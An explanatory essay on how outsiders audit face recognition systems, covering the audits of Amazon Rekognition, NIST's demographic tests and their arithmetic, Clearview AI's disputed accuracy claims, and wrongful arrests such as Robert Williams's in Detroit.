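In January 2019, Matt Wood of Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, called the follow-up's results misleading in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature of Rekognition, Amazon's product. They tested the feature that describes a face, for instance as smiling or female, but the police use a separate feature that matches one face to another. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about press coverage and called the two features "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

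Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold and had tested a version that predated significant improvements Amazon made in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it labelled gender. It had also compared parliamentary photos with a million faces from MegaFace and found no false matches at a threshold of 99 per cent.

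Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports her reply to the company. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. She asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since they may keep running old ones. She added that a system can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, and that Amazon had not published enough about its test photos, including who was in them, for anyone to assess its claim of equal accuracy.

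Amazon was right on its central point that mislabelling a woman as a man is not a false match, and a product could be bad at one task and good at the other. The audit gave grounds for suspicion about face matching but did not measure it. NIST later did, and found large demographic differences in false matches. Amazon's complaint about versions is weaker, because the August test measured what Amazon was selling in August. Amazon's own tests may well have been sound, but outsiders could not check them, whereas Amazon could rebuild the auditors' test from their paper.

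Amazon and the researchers also disagreed about who had refused to talk. Wood wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* reports that at least 25 prominent AI researchers, some employed by Amazon's competitors, later signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to the police.

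### The test on members of Congress

Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes an earlier audit of face matching in Amazon's Rekognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos in Rekognition and searched it for every member of the US Congress. The software matched 28 of them to somebody else's arrest photo, in a test that cost $12.33 to run.

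Searching for 535 members of Congress in a gallery of 25,000 involves about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is roughly one in 480,000. With a gallery of that size, that error rate was enough to wrongly match one member in 19. People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress and nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. This is consistent with the gender audits, but it is based on about 11 people.

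The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80 per cent. Amazon replied that 80 per cent suits many general purposes but not public safety, for which it recommended 99 per cent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reproduces part of the reply. Amazon repeated the test at 99 per cent with a gallery 30 times as large and found no false matches, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

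This is a fair technical point, but a false match count of zero does not show how many true matches the stricter threshold missed. The ACLU's test could not measure missed matches either, because the ACLU searched for members of Congress among photos of other people.

Amazon's advice had been less clear than its reply implied. According to a timeline from the ACLU (2018), the company recommended a confidence threshold of 95 per cent on 26 July and 99 per cent the next day. A guide that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, in 2017 used 85 per cent for searching arrest photos. The sheriff's office later said, in a statement quoted by Biometric Update, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". It said it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. The ACLU had not used the setting Amazon recommended to the police, but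 a police customer that Amazon held up as a good example did not use it either.

The ACLU also withheld its arrest photos, so Comparitech, a technology review site, had to use four other sets of 25,000 photos when it repeated the experiment. An audit that others cannot rerun has some of the same weakness as a company's private test, even when anyone can use the product.

### How the access closed

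IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and shut down the service that the auditors had tested. Microsoft made a more selective change on 21 June 2022, when it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering labels for emotion, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. The labels were unavailable to new customers from that day, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft kept selling face matching, but customers now had to apply for it and explain what they wanted it for.

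Microsoft said it was withdrawing its emotion labels because experts do not agree on what an emotion is, the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups, and people could use the labels to discriminate. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*, connects the decision to years of criticism from activists and academics who said such tools should not be sold. The company kept the labels for some tools that help disabled people, such as its Seeing AI app.

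The rules have since become narrower. Microsoft now offers face matching only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and decides at its "sole discretion" whom to admit. The approved uses listed in Microsoft's *Transparency Note* include checking identities, controlling access to buildings and finding missing people, but not research or auditing. Anyone can still use the feature that finds faces in a picture, so an outsider could at least test whether it misses darker faces more often, the problem that Buolamwini first ran into.

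For the gender labels, I find nothing to regret in the loss of the test, because

 the faulty function went with it. Nobody needs to audit a label that no customer can buy. Face matching is different. Approved customers still use it on the public, and its errors can still harm people, but an outsider can no longer test it just by opening an account. Some vetting is reasonable, since the same open access would let a stalker or a repressive government use the software. A company worried about those users could still admit auditors as a category of their own.

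Microsoft offers its customers tools for measuring fairness on their own photos. These may well catch errors, especially ones caused by a customer's poor lighting or cameras. But a customer has no duty to publish what it finds, and may not want to reveal that its entry system fails on some groups.

Contracts can also discourage audits. Auditors who use a service in ways its supplier has not advertised risk breaching the terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. In the gender audits, researchers reduced this risk by using the products as an ordinary software developer would. Microsoft's access rules restrict who may use face matching and for what purpose. They do not ban publishing test results, but they refer customers to further contract terms.

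### The privacy cost of audit photos

Audits can also harm the people they are meant to protect, partly because auditors need to collect photos. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn of such harm in *Saving Face*, which sets out five ethical concerns about auditing commercial face products. For example, IBM responded to the 2018 audit by building Diversity in Faces to correct the shortage of varied faces, using photos that Flickr users had shared without knowing they would end up in a face recognition dataset. A narrow audit can also encourage companies to fix only the groups and tasks it measures.

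*Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains that the League no longer provides the parliamentarians' photos because European data protection law now covers many of them. The League decided to release the products' original outputs instead. Researchers can use these to recheck the 2018 calculations, but they can't test a new product on the same faces.

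Sony's researchers tried to build a test set without this problem. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a public collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their photos, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. Half of the participants earned at least 12 times the local minimum wage for their time. The researchers also painted over bystanders and number plates.

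Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets used to test fairness. Seven had been withdrawn, and only four mentioned consent. An auditor without a suitable dataset could use legally risky photos, rely on private ones that outsiders can't inspect, or skip the test.

Obtaining consent made FHIBE expensive to build, and the dataset is small for measuring rare errors. Dividing the people in it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Nine images make at most 36 pairs, far too few to detect a false match rate of one in 10,000 or compare that rate between groups. Broader groups provide many more pairs, so FHIBE can still reveal large differences. But an auditor would need Microsoft's permission to use it to test the company's face matching.

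## NIST tests of unpublished face recognition algorithms

NIST can test face recognition algorithms that other outsiders can't, because companies voluntarily send it their software and NIST holds millions of photos that American agencies took of travellers, immigrants and people under arrest.

In 2023, NIST split its testing programme, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), in two, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) tests software that examines face images for other purposes, such as estimating age.

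### How a company enters

The tests are free and open to developers anywhere in the world. A developer signs an agreement that allows NIST to publish the results. It then adapts its software to a public programming interface and runs a validation package, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. It sends NIST a compiled library, which is software already translated into machine instructions, so NIST can run it without seeing the original code. NIST accepts a new version from each developer at most once every four months.

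The developer never sees the test photos. NIST mixes same-person and different-person comparisons in random order so that the software can't exploit the sequence, and it doesn't let the software learn from the photos. It then publishes the error rates with the developer's name and the version tested. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists who run the programme, describes this as a black-box test that protects companies' intellectual property and points out that it is not a certification.

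Companies have a commercial reason to take part. Biometric Update says that many public and private buyers expect a NIST result, and some require one.

### The 2019 demographic study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; NISTIR 8280) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers for demographic differences. It used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, drawn from US arrest photos, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the arrest photos had race labels. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

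False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the arrest photos, they were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women's rates were usually two to five times men's. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

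Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three. Black people had the lowest rate in the arrest photos, but in the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Grother and colleagues warned that the arrest-photo result might reflect how many years separated the two pictures of each person, since ageing causes many missed matches.

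Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern. Their false match rates on East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than on white faces. The obvious explanation is that Chinese companies trained their software on more East Asian faces. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* now attributes false match differences to a lack of variety in training photos and to developers not training for equal rates. This is plausible, but the 2019 study didn't try to establish causes, and a black-box test doesn't reveal what photos a developer used.

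Six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks) supplied search algorithms with stable false match rates across groups, which showed that the differences were avoidable. One of NEC's algorithms was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. Idemia had publicly described how it kept the rates stable. When a company keeps its method secret, competitors can learn from NIST's results that a problem is solvable, but not how to solve it.

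Grother and colleagues also corrected a common flaw in published research. Most academic studies adjusted the threshold for each group until all had the same false match rate, then compared missed matches, which hides any difference in false matches. NIST instead applied one threshold to everyone, as real systems usually do, and reported both false matches and missed matches.

People drew opposite conclusions from the study. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, said it showed that face recognition algorithms "across the board" were not ready for use. ITIF replied in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms had tiny differences and that NIST accepts software from anyone, including weak developers. The six exceptions contradict Privacy SOS's claim, but ITIF's argument applies only to people whose faces are searched with one of the best algorithms. Grother and colleagues refused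 to average the algorithms' results, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs.

### Results since then

In 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition NIST fake news or old views* complained that people still cited the 2019 study as evidence of alarming bias in modern software. NIST's newer results only partly support that complaint. Its guide to the search results, updated in December 2025, says that leading algorithms are very accurate and that some developers have dealt with demographic differences. It also says that leading algorithms generally still distribute their errors unevenly.

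The current search test uses a gallery of 727,975 border photos of 349,746 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 visa-style photos, only some of which show people in the gallery. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery returns a false match, then applies the same threshold to everyone else. With one algorithm, two in five searches for East Asian women returned a false match, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

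Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to match a stranger from her own group. NIST divides by group size to estimate the underlying rate, which still leaves a roughly 60-fold difference.

NIST also tests one-to-one matching, in which software compares two photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports how often algorithms falsely match photos of strangers of the same sex, age group and region, at a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Grother's June 2026 talk includes the example of a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, which falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. He also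 highlighted a search algorithm that, for East Asian women, returned a false match in one search in 16.

The best companies now advertise low demographic differences. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest search tests, including the largest, which used a gallery of 12 million people. It also claimed a "top tier" position for fairness in false matches.

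### Searching a gallery of 12 million

Suppose the software makes one false match per million comparisons and the police search a gallery of 12 million for someone who isn't in it. The expected number of false matches is the gallery size *N* times the false match rate *f*:

*N* × *f* = 12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

If the person belongs to a group with ten times that rate, the search returns about 120 false matches. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used a gallery this large, with photos of 12.3 million people.

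NIST's main measure for searches is the share that return at least one false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this share as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which in the example is over 99.999 per cent for both groups. The measure would show almost no difference between them, even though one group gets ten times as many wrong names. In practice, an operator who wanted few false matches would choose a much stricter threshold. Limiting false matches to one search in 500 would require a false match rate of about one in 6 billion. At that threshold, a group with ten times the rate would get a false match in about one search in 50.

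The calculation assumes that the searched person has the same chance of matching everybody in the gallery. In reality, people mostly match strangers of their own sex, age and origin. If the tenfold rate applied only to the tenth of the gallery that belonged to the person's own group, those 1.2 million people would produce 12 false matches and the other 10.8 million would produce about 11. The total would be 23 instead of 120. NIST's general formula therefore adds up the groups separately:

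expected false matches for group *i* = Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ *n*ⱼ

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from groups *i* and *j* falsely match. A group that is a minority in the gallery can still have the most expected false matches per search. NIST's guide uses a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match other women at a rate of one in 100,000 and men falsely match other men at a rate of one in 10 million. A search for a woman then produces 25 times as many expected false matches as a search for a man. The total for each group also depends on how often the operator searches for its members.

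The formula for the share of searches that return a false match also treats comparisons as independent, but lookalikes such as twins make errors cluster. And it assumes that the software compares the new photo with every gallery photo separately. Most search algorithms do, but a significant minority either adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery or index the templates and check only some of them. With some algorithms, the share of searches that return a false match barely rises as the gallery grows, and the same design can reduce demographic differences. NIST has to run actual searches to test these algorithms, because the formula gives the wrong answer for them.

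It doesn't describe a typical police investigation either, because those searches use no threshold. Without one, the system returns the same number of wrong faces for every person who isn't in the database, whatever their group.

### What the tests leave out

The 2019 study did not test the officers who review search results, though Grother and colleagues noted evidence that people can be poor at comparing faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that adding a human check may not be enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its mistakes occur in difficult cases.

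Operators also choose their own thresholds, often on a supplier's recommendation, which may be based on a different mix of people from those the operator searches for. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which limits false matches in that group but produces more missed matches for everyone.

Critics have objected most to the photos. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argued in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that NIST's pictures are "overly ideal" compared with those in real use. NIST replies in its guide that large differences in false matches appear even with good photos, so testers don't need bad photos to find them. That is right about false matches, but a police force can't tell from this how often the software will fail on footage from its own cameras. NIST acknowledges that poor photos can widen or narrow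 the differences, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have not yet fully measured this effect. Grother showed in his 2026 talk that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give two strangers a high similarity score. NIST has also tested recognition in video, though the 2019 study used no video surveillance or internet images.

A company's customers may not use the version NIST tested. Companies submit prototypes, which may never become products, and customers may keep old software for years. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) found that one NEC algorithm, built to prepare templates quickly, missed twenty times as many people as another from the same company. In his talk, Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily.

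NIST can't test software that a company never submits. Companies can also try several versions privately and submit only the best, so the published results probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is. Clearview AI was already selling face search to the police before it entered NIST's tests.

### Compared with publication

NIST's tests have advantages over published papers for measuring error rates. NIST can measure a product whose design is completely secret, whereas outsiders couldn't measure Facebook's own DeepFace system even though the company had published its design in detail. NIST has enough photos to detect rare false matches, and developers never see those photos, so they can't train on the test as they can with a public collection. Companies also have to accept the same test as their competitors. Gender Shades, by contrast, could test only features that suppliers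 sold openly.

Outsiders have to trust NIST, because they can't repeat its tests without the software and the photos. NIST reduces this problem by publishing its methods and detailed results, including more than 1,200 pages of charts with the 2019 study. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the charts, but not whether NIST labelled the photos correctly. Privacy is also only partly protected, because although the photos don't circulate, the people in them gave them to border officers or police for purposes other than testing software.

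Publishing results by name can encourage companies to improve, but companies improve what raises their ranking. NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017, yet Grother and colleagues conceded in 2019 that developers mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall, and planned to report results in a way that would push companies towards equal false match rates. NIST now publishes summary measures of demographic differences, including how far the worst group's error rate exceeds the geometric mean. Idemia's advertisement suggests that companies care about these measures, but it is weak evidence that the measures caused any improvement, since Idemia already had one of the six stable algorithms in 2019.

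The programme also depends on continued public funding because entry is free. Tests can lapse: according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, NIST restarted its fingerprint search test after a gap of 13 years. If the face tests stopped, a private laboratory could copy the procedure but would struggle to obtain millions of government photos. Entry is also voluntary, so the programme works best when buyers insist on seeing a result.

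Even a bad result has no automatic consequence, because NIST does not license face recognition products. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Lawmakers could require a minimum score, but the ACLU of Missouri objects that relying on test scores alone would hide deeper problems and overstate safety in real use. NIST recommends that owners test the algorithm they use on their own photos, but it can't require this.

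## Clearview AI and wrongful arrests in the United States

American police officers had been using Clearview AI's face search for more than two years when NIST first tested the company's software in 2021, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing*. Clearview collected the photos in its gallery from public websites, but published neither its software nor a list of its customers. The only accuracy tests it advertised were ones it had run or arranged itself.

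### A private product built on public research

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, founded Clearview with Richard Schwartz, who had worked for Rudy Giuliani when Giuliani was mayor of New York. Ton-That's earlier products included Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos. In the New York Times podcast episode *The End of Privacy as We Know It?* (2020), he told the reporter Kashmir Hill that he had never really studied AI before. Hill thought he had become interested in face recognition by reading research papers. He therefore resembles the person Shevlane and Dafoe worry about most, someone skilled enough to apply published research but not to discover it.

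Hill pointed out that other companies also had algorithms that worked well. Clearview differed in its willingness to scrape photos, copying them automatically from websites such as Facebook, Twitter and Venmo without asking the people in them. Google had said in 2011 that it was holding back a tool of this kind because people could use it in a very bad way. Hill (2020) revealed in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* that Clearview had more than three billion images by January 2020. By late 2021 it had more than 10 billion.

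Clearview had been selling its app to police forces since 2017, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020). Officers could try it free for 30 days, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had done so by the time of Hill's article. Many got results that government databases had never given them, because the app could work with faces partly covered or turned to the side.

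### How Hill uncovered the company

At the end of 2019, Clearview's name appeared in court papers from a Florida robbery case. Hill's investigation began with a tip from someone who had obtained documents from police departments, including a memo about the company. The office address on Clearview's website did not exist. The only employee listed on LinkedIn, a sales manager called John Good, was Ton-That using a false name.

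Hill asked several officers to search for her face, but the app found none of her many online photos. One officer told her that Clearview phoned within ten minutes to ask why he had uploaded a picture of a *New York Times* reporter, and that his account was then deactivated. Ton-That blamed the missing results on a software bug, but Hill did not believe him. When he later searched for her himself, the app found photos of her that she had never seen.

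If Hill was right, Clearview could watch individual searches and change their results. That would undermine any black-box test by an outsider known to the company, since it could control what the tester saw. NIST's tests avoid this problem because NIST runs the software itself.

Ton-That told Hill that Clearview sold only to law enforcement, but she learned that it also had a few private customers. A data breach in early 2020 showed that it had many private customers, according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*. Outsiders learned who was using the system from a tip, a court file and stolen data, and learned very little from the company or the police.

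### A perfect score on legislators' photos

Clearview's main evidence of accuracy was a short document by three people it had chosen. In *Accuracy Test Report*, Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) described searching Clearview's gallery, then 2.8 billion images, for the 834 members of Congress and the California and Texas legislatures. They judged whether the two top-ranked results for each legislator showed the right person. They found no mistakes and rated Clearview "100% accurate" across all racial and demographic groups, but gave no separate figures for any group.

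The panel said it had used the same basic method as the ACLU's test of Amazon's software on members of Congress. The ACLU objected with good reason, because the two tests measure different errors. The ACLU had searched for politicians among other people's arrest photos, whereas Clearview searched a gallery that contained photos of the politicians themselves. The panel's test therefore could not measure how often the system would return a false match when the police searched for somebody who was not in the gallery, a question the ACLU raised in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product*.

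The test was also easy. Politicians have many clear photos online, possibly including the ones the panel used for its searches. With several correct photos available, the software could put two of them at the top of the list and still return strangers further down, where the panel did not look. Even apart from these problems, a run of 834 searches without a mistake is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 280.

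Clearview had sent the document to the North Miami police as part of a sales pitch, and Haskins and Mac, two BuzzFeed News reporters, obtained it through a public records request. Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State, told them he knew Schwartz, and Nicholas Cassimatis, an AI researcher, said he had met Ton-That through a mutual friend. Both said they were unpaid. Adam Harvey, who had traced the misuse of public photo collections, noted that nobody on the panel seemed to have worked on face recognition. He said the document didn't contain enough information to validate its claim.

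Clearview had earlier told Atlanta police that it scored 98.6 per cent on MegaFace, the University of Washington's public test. It later admitted that nobody outside the company had verified the figure, and it refused to show BuzzFeed News the results. A company could run a public test privately and advertise its score without releasing the evidence.

Ton-That argued in defence that his company had searched a gallery more than 100,000 times larger than the ACLU's, which made the task harder. A larger gallery contains more lookalikes, but it also contains more photos of each politician, and the software got credit for finding any two of them. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the organisation's name from its website on 28 January 2020 but kept the claim that independent experts had certified its accuracy.

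### What NIST confirmed in 2021

Clearview first submitted its software to NIST's test of one-to-one matching, although the police were not using it for that. Ton-That gave two reasons in Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. NIST had required companies to pass that test before entering the search test, though it dropped the rule while Clearview was preparing its entry, and only the one-to-one test reported results by demographic group. Clearview's algorithm was more than 99 per cent accurate for every group and ranked in the top ten of more than 300 entries.

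After NIST's search results came out in November 2021, Clearview AI announced that its algorithm had correctly matched 99.85 per cent of arrest photos in a gallery of 12 million and had come first among American developers. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* confirms that the algorithm finished in the top ten in several categories. The results showed that Ton-That had not been bluffing about the quality of his software, though sceptics had some reason to suspect he was.

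However, the results did not confirm the "100% accurate" claim. The 99.85 per cent figure comes from what NIST calls investigation mode, in which the software ranks faces without a threshold and a search succeeds if the right person comes first. About 15 searches in 10,000 failed. More importantly, everyone counted in that figure was in the gallery, so, like the panel's test, it doesn't show what happens when the suspect is not in the gallery.

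Clearview's real gallery held about 10 billion faces, roughly 800 times as many as NIST's 12 million. If its software falsely matched one pair of strangers in a billion, and errors grew in proportion to the gallery, a search for someone who wasn't there would produce a false match about once in 83 attempts at NIST's size. At Clearview's size, each search would produce about 10 false matches. Outsiders had no measurements from a gallery close to that size.

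NIST's results also did not necessarily apply to the software the police had used. In October 2021 Ton-That said the company was still "in the process of rolling out" the tested algorithm, so searches from the previous few years had used a different one. A company's best accuracy figure can also depend heavily on the photos. When NIST tested a newer Clearview algorithm in 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million people, the algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.08 per cent of searches with good frontal arrest photos, 0.74 per cent with webcam pictures and 4.42 per cent with profile views. These errors were missed matches rather than false ones.

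### Orders to stop collecting faces

Privacy regulators examined Clearview before most of its accuracy claims had been tested. In a joint investigation with its British counterpart, Australia's information commissioner found that the company had collected Australians' biometric data unfairly and without consent. According to Biometric Update, the commissioner also found that Clearview had failed to take steps to ensure that the information was accurate. The commissioner rejected Clearview's arguments that the data was not protected and that an American company did not have to comply, and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' facial data and destroy what it held. By December 2021, Canada had also found that Clearview had broken its privacy laws, and the company faced lawsuits in two American states, according to Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business*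 (2021).

Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and PayPal had meanwhile sent letters demanding that Clearview stop taking photos from their sites. Ton-That answered that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave him a right to collect public photos. New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told police in the state to stop using the app after he found himself in one of Clearview's promotional videos.

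The Australian order addressed the wrong done to people whose faces Clearview had copied. It did not require the company to publish error rates or a log of police searches, which outsiders would need to learn how often the product matched a face to the wrong person. The best evidence about mistakes in police searches comes from lawsuits, and the most detailed case involved a different supplier.

### Robert Williams's arrest

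On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later the police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, although he had not been there. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search from police records and sworn testimony. The shop's security contractor gave the police three still images from its cameras, all dark and taken at an angle, with the face partly hidden by the cap. In March 2019 the Detroit police forwarded them to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one and cropped it to make the probe image, the photo submitted for a search.

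The analyst used software from DataWorks Plus to search about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photos. The software ran two algorithms, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC. Each was set to return either 243 candidates or none, and both returned 243. An FBI system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, returned none.

Williams was ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's. The photo Rank One returned came from an expired driving licence. His current licence photo was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it. The analyst still picked him out by eye, although she recorded that the probe image was "poor" and that she could not properly see features including the ears, eyebrows, hairline, jaw and overall shape of the face. Her supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

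The search had produced several reasons for doubt, but most of them did not reach Detroit. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report sent there omitted the similarity score and the other candidates. It did carry a warning, partly in red, that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want its employees to appear in court. Bussa instead showed six photos, including Williams's current licence picture, to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the photos with a still from the same video and chose Williams.

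This identification added little evidence beyond the search result. Face search software finds people who resemble the picture, so a witness who compares the result with that picture is quite likely to agree. Bussa's warrant request described the search as a "hit". The complaint alleges that he did not disclose that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the probe image was poor or that the matching photo was out of date. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant without seeing the video.

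Detroit changed its rules in September 2019 to forbid face recognition in cases of non-violent theft, but it did not review earlier leads. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and nobody had asked him where he was. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

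### What the lawsuit revealed and changed

The ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart* reports that Williams learned why the police had suspected him only because an officer let it slip during questioning. His lawsuit forced the police to hand over far more than any reporter had obtained, including the lead report, suppliers' sales proposals and an internal memo about the arrest. State police staff had to testify about how the search worked, and their testimony revealed that the lists had a fixed length. The ACLU has put many of these documents online. This thorough examination covered a single search and took more than four years from the arrest to the settlement.

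Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) but did not admit liability. The settlement terms, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), address the specific failures in the case. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up, and they must have separate, reliable evidence before they hold the line-up. They may run face recognition searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions.

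The new rules also require the police to pass on the kind of information that was lost in Williams's case. Every lead report must include the original probe image, any changes made to it and anything about it that might make the result unreliable. It must also give the date of the matching photo and the number of other photos of the same person in the database. A reader of such a report could have noticed that the software had overlooked Williams's current licence. The report must accompany any warrant request and go to the prosecutor if charges follow.

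Detroit also agreed to review arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. The police department's own Civil Rights Division carries out the review. If the division finds arrests without independent evidence, the department must tell the prosecutor, but the clause does not require it to tell the people it arrested. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

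### The Washington Post's count

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined documents from 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their face recognition use. According to a passage from the article quoted by Slashdot, 15 of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of the arrests broke the departments' own rules. One officer wrote of a "100% match", which is meaningless for software that only ranks similar faces.

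The *Post* found at least eight wrongful arrests, two of them previously unreported. According to Fortune (2025), the police in most of these cases had not checked basic facts such as alibis and had ignored evidence pointing to someone else, even DNA and fingerprints. The ACLU of Georgia now counts "more than a dozen" wrongful arrests.

The figure of 15 departments out of 23 is alarming, but it isn't a national rate, because the *Post* could study only departments with detailed records. Departments without them may well be worse. In *Arrested by AI*, its summary for the Online Journalism Awards, the newspaper refers to "zero scientific testing on the reliability of these tools". That goes too far, since NIST has tested many of the algorithms, but the whole police procedure, from a blurry still to an arrest, remains largely untested.

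Six of the first seven people known to have been wrongfully arrested were black, according to Biometric Update. NIST's finding that many algorithms produce more false matches for black people could explain part of this, as could differences in whom the police search for or whose photos are in the databases. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes.

### Why most false matches stay hidden

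Williams's search returned 486 photos, nearly all of which must have shown innocent people, and led to one arrest. The other people on the lists presumably never knew they were on them. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. When a search for one person returns hundreds of faces, most of them must be wrong, and the danger begins when an officer chooses one.

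Outsiders can count a wrongful arrest only if the case collapses, the person learns that face recognition was involved, and somebody then makes it public. If half the cases that reached each stage got past it, one in eight would be counted. The real proportions are unknown, and the second stage may be the hardest. According to an article stored in the AI Incident Database, the *Post* found in 2024 that hundreds of Americans had been arrested after a face recognition match and that many never knew about the match, because the police seldom disclose it. Some departments used deliberately vague wording in their reports.

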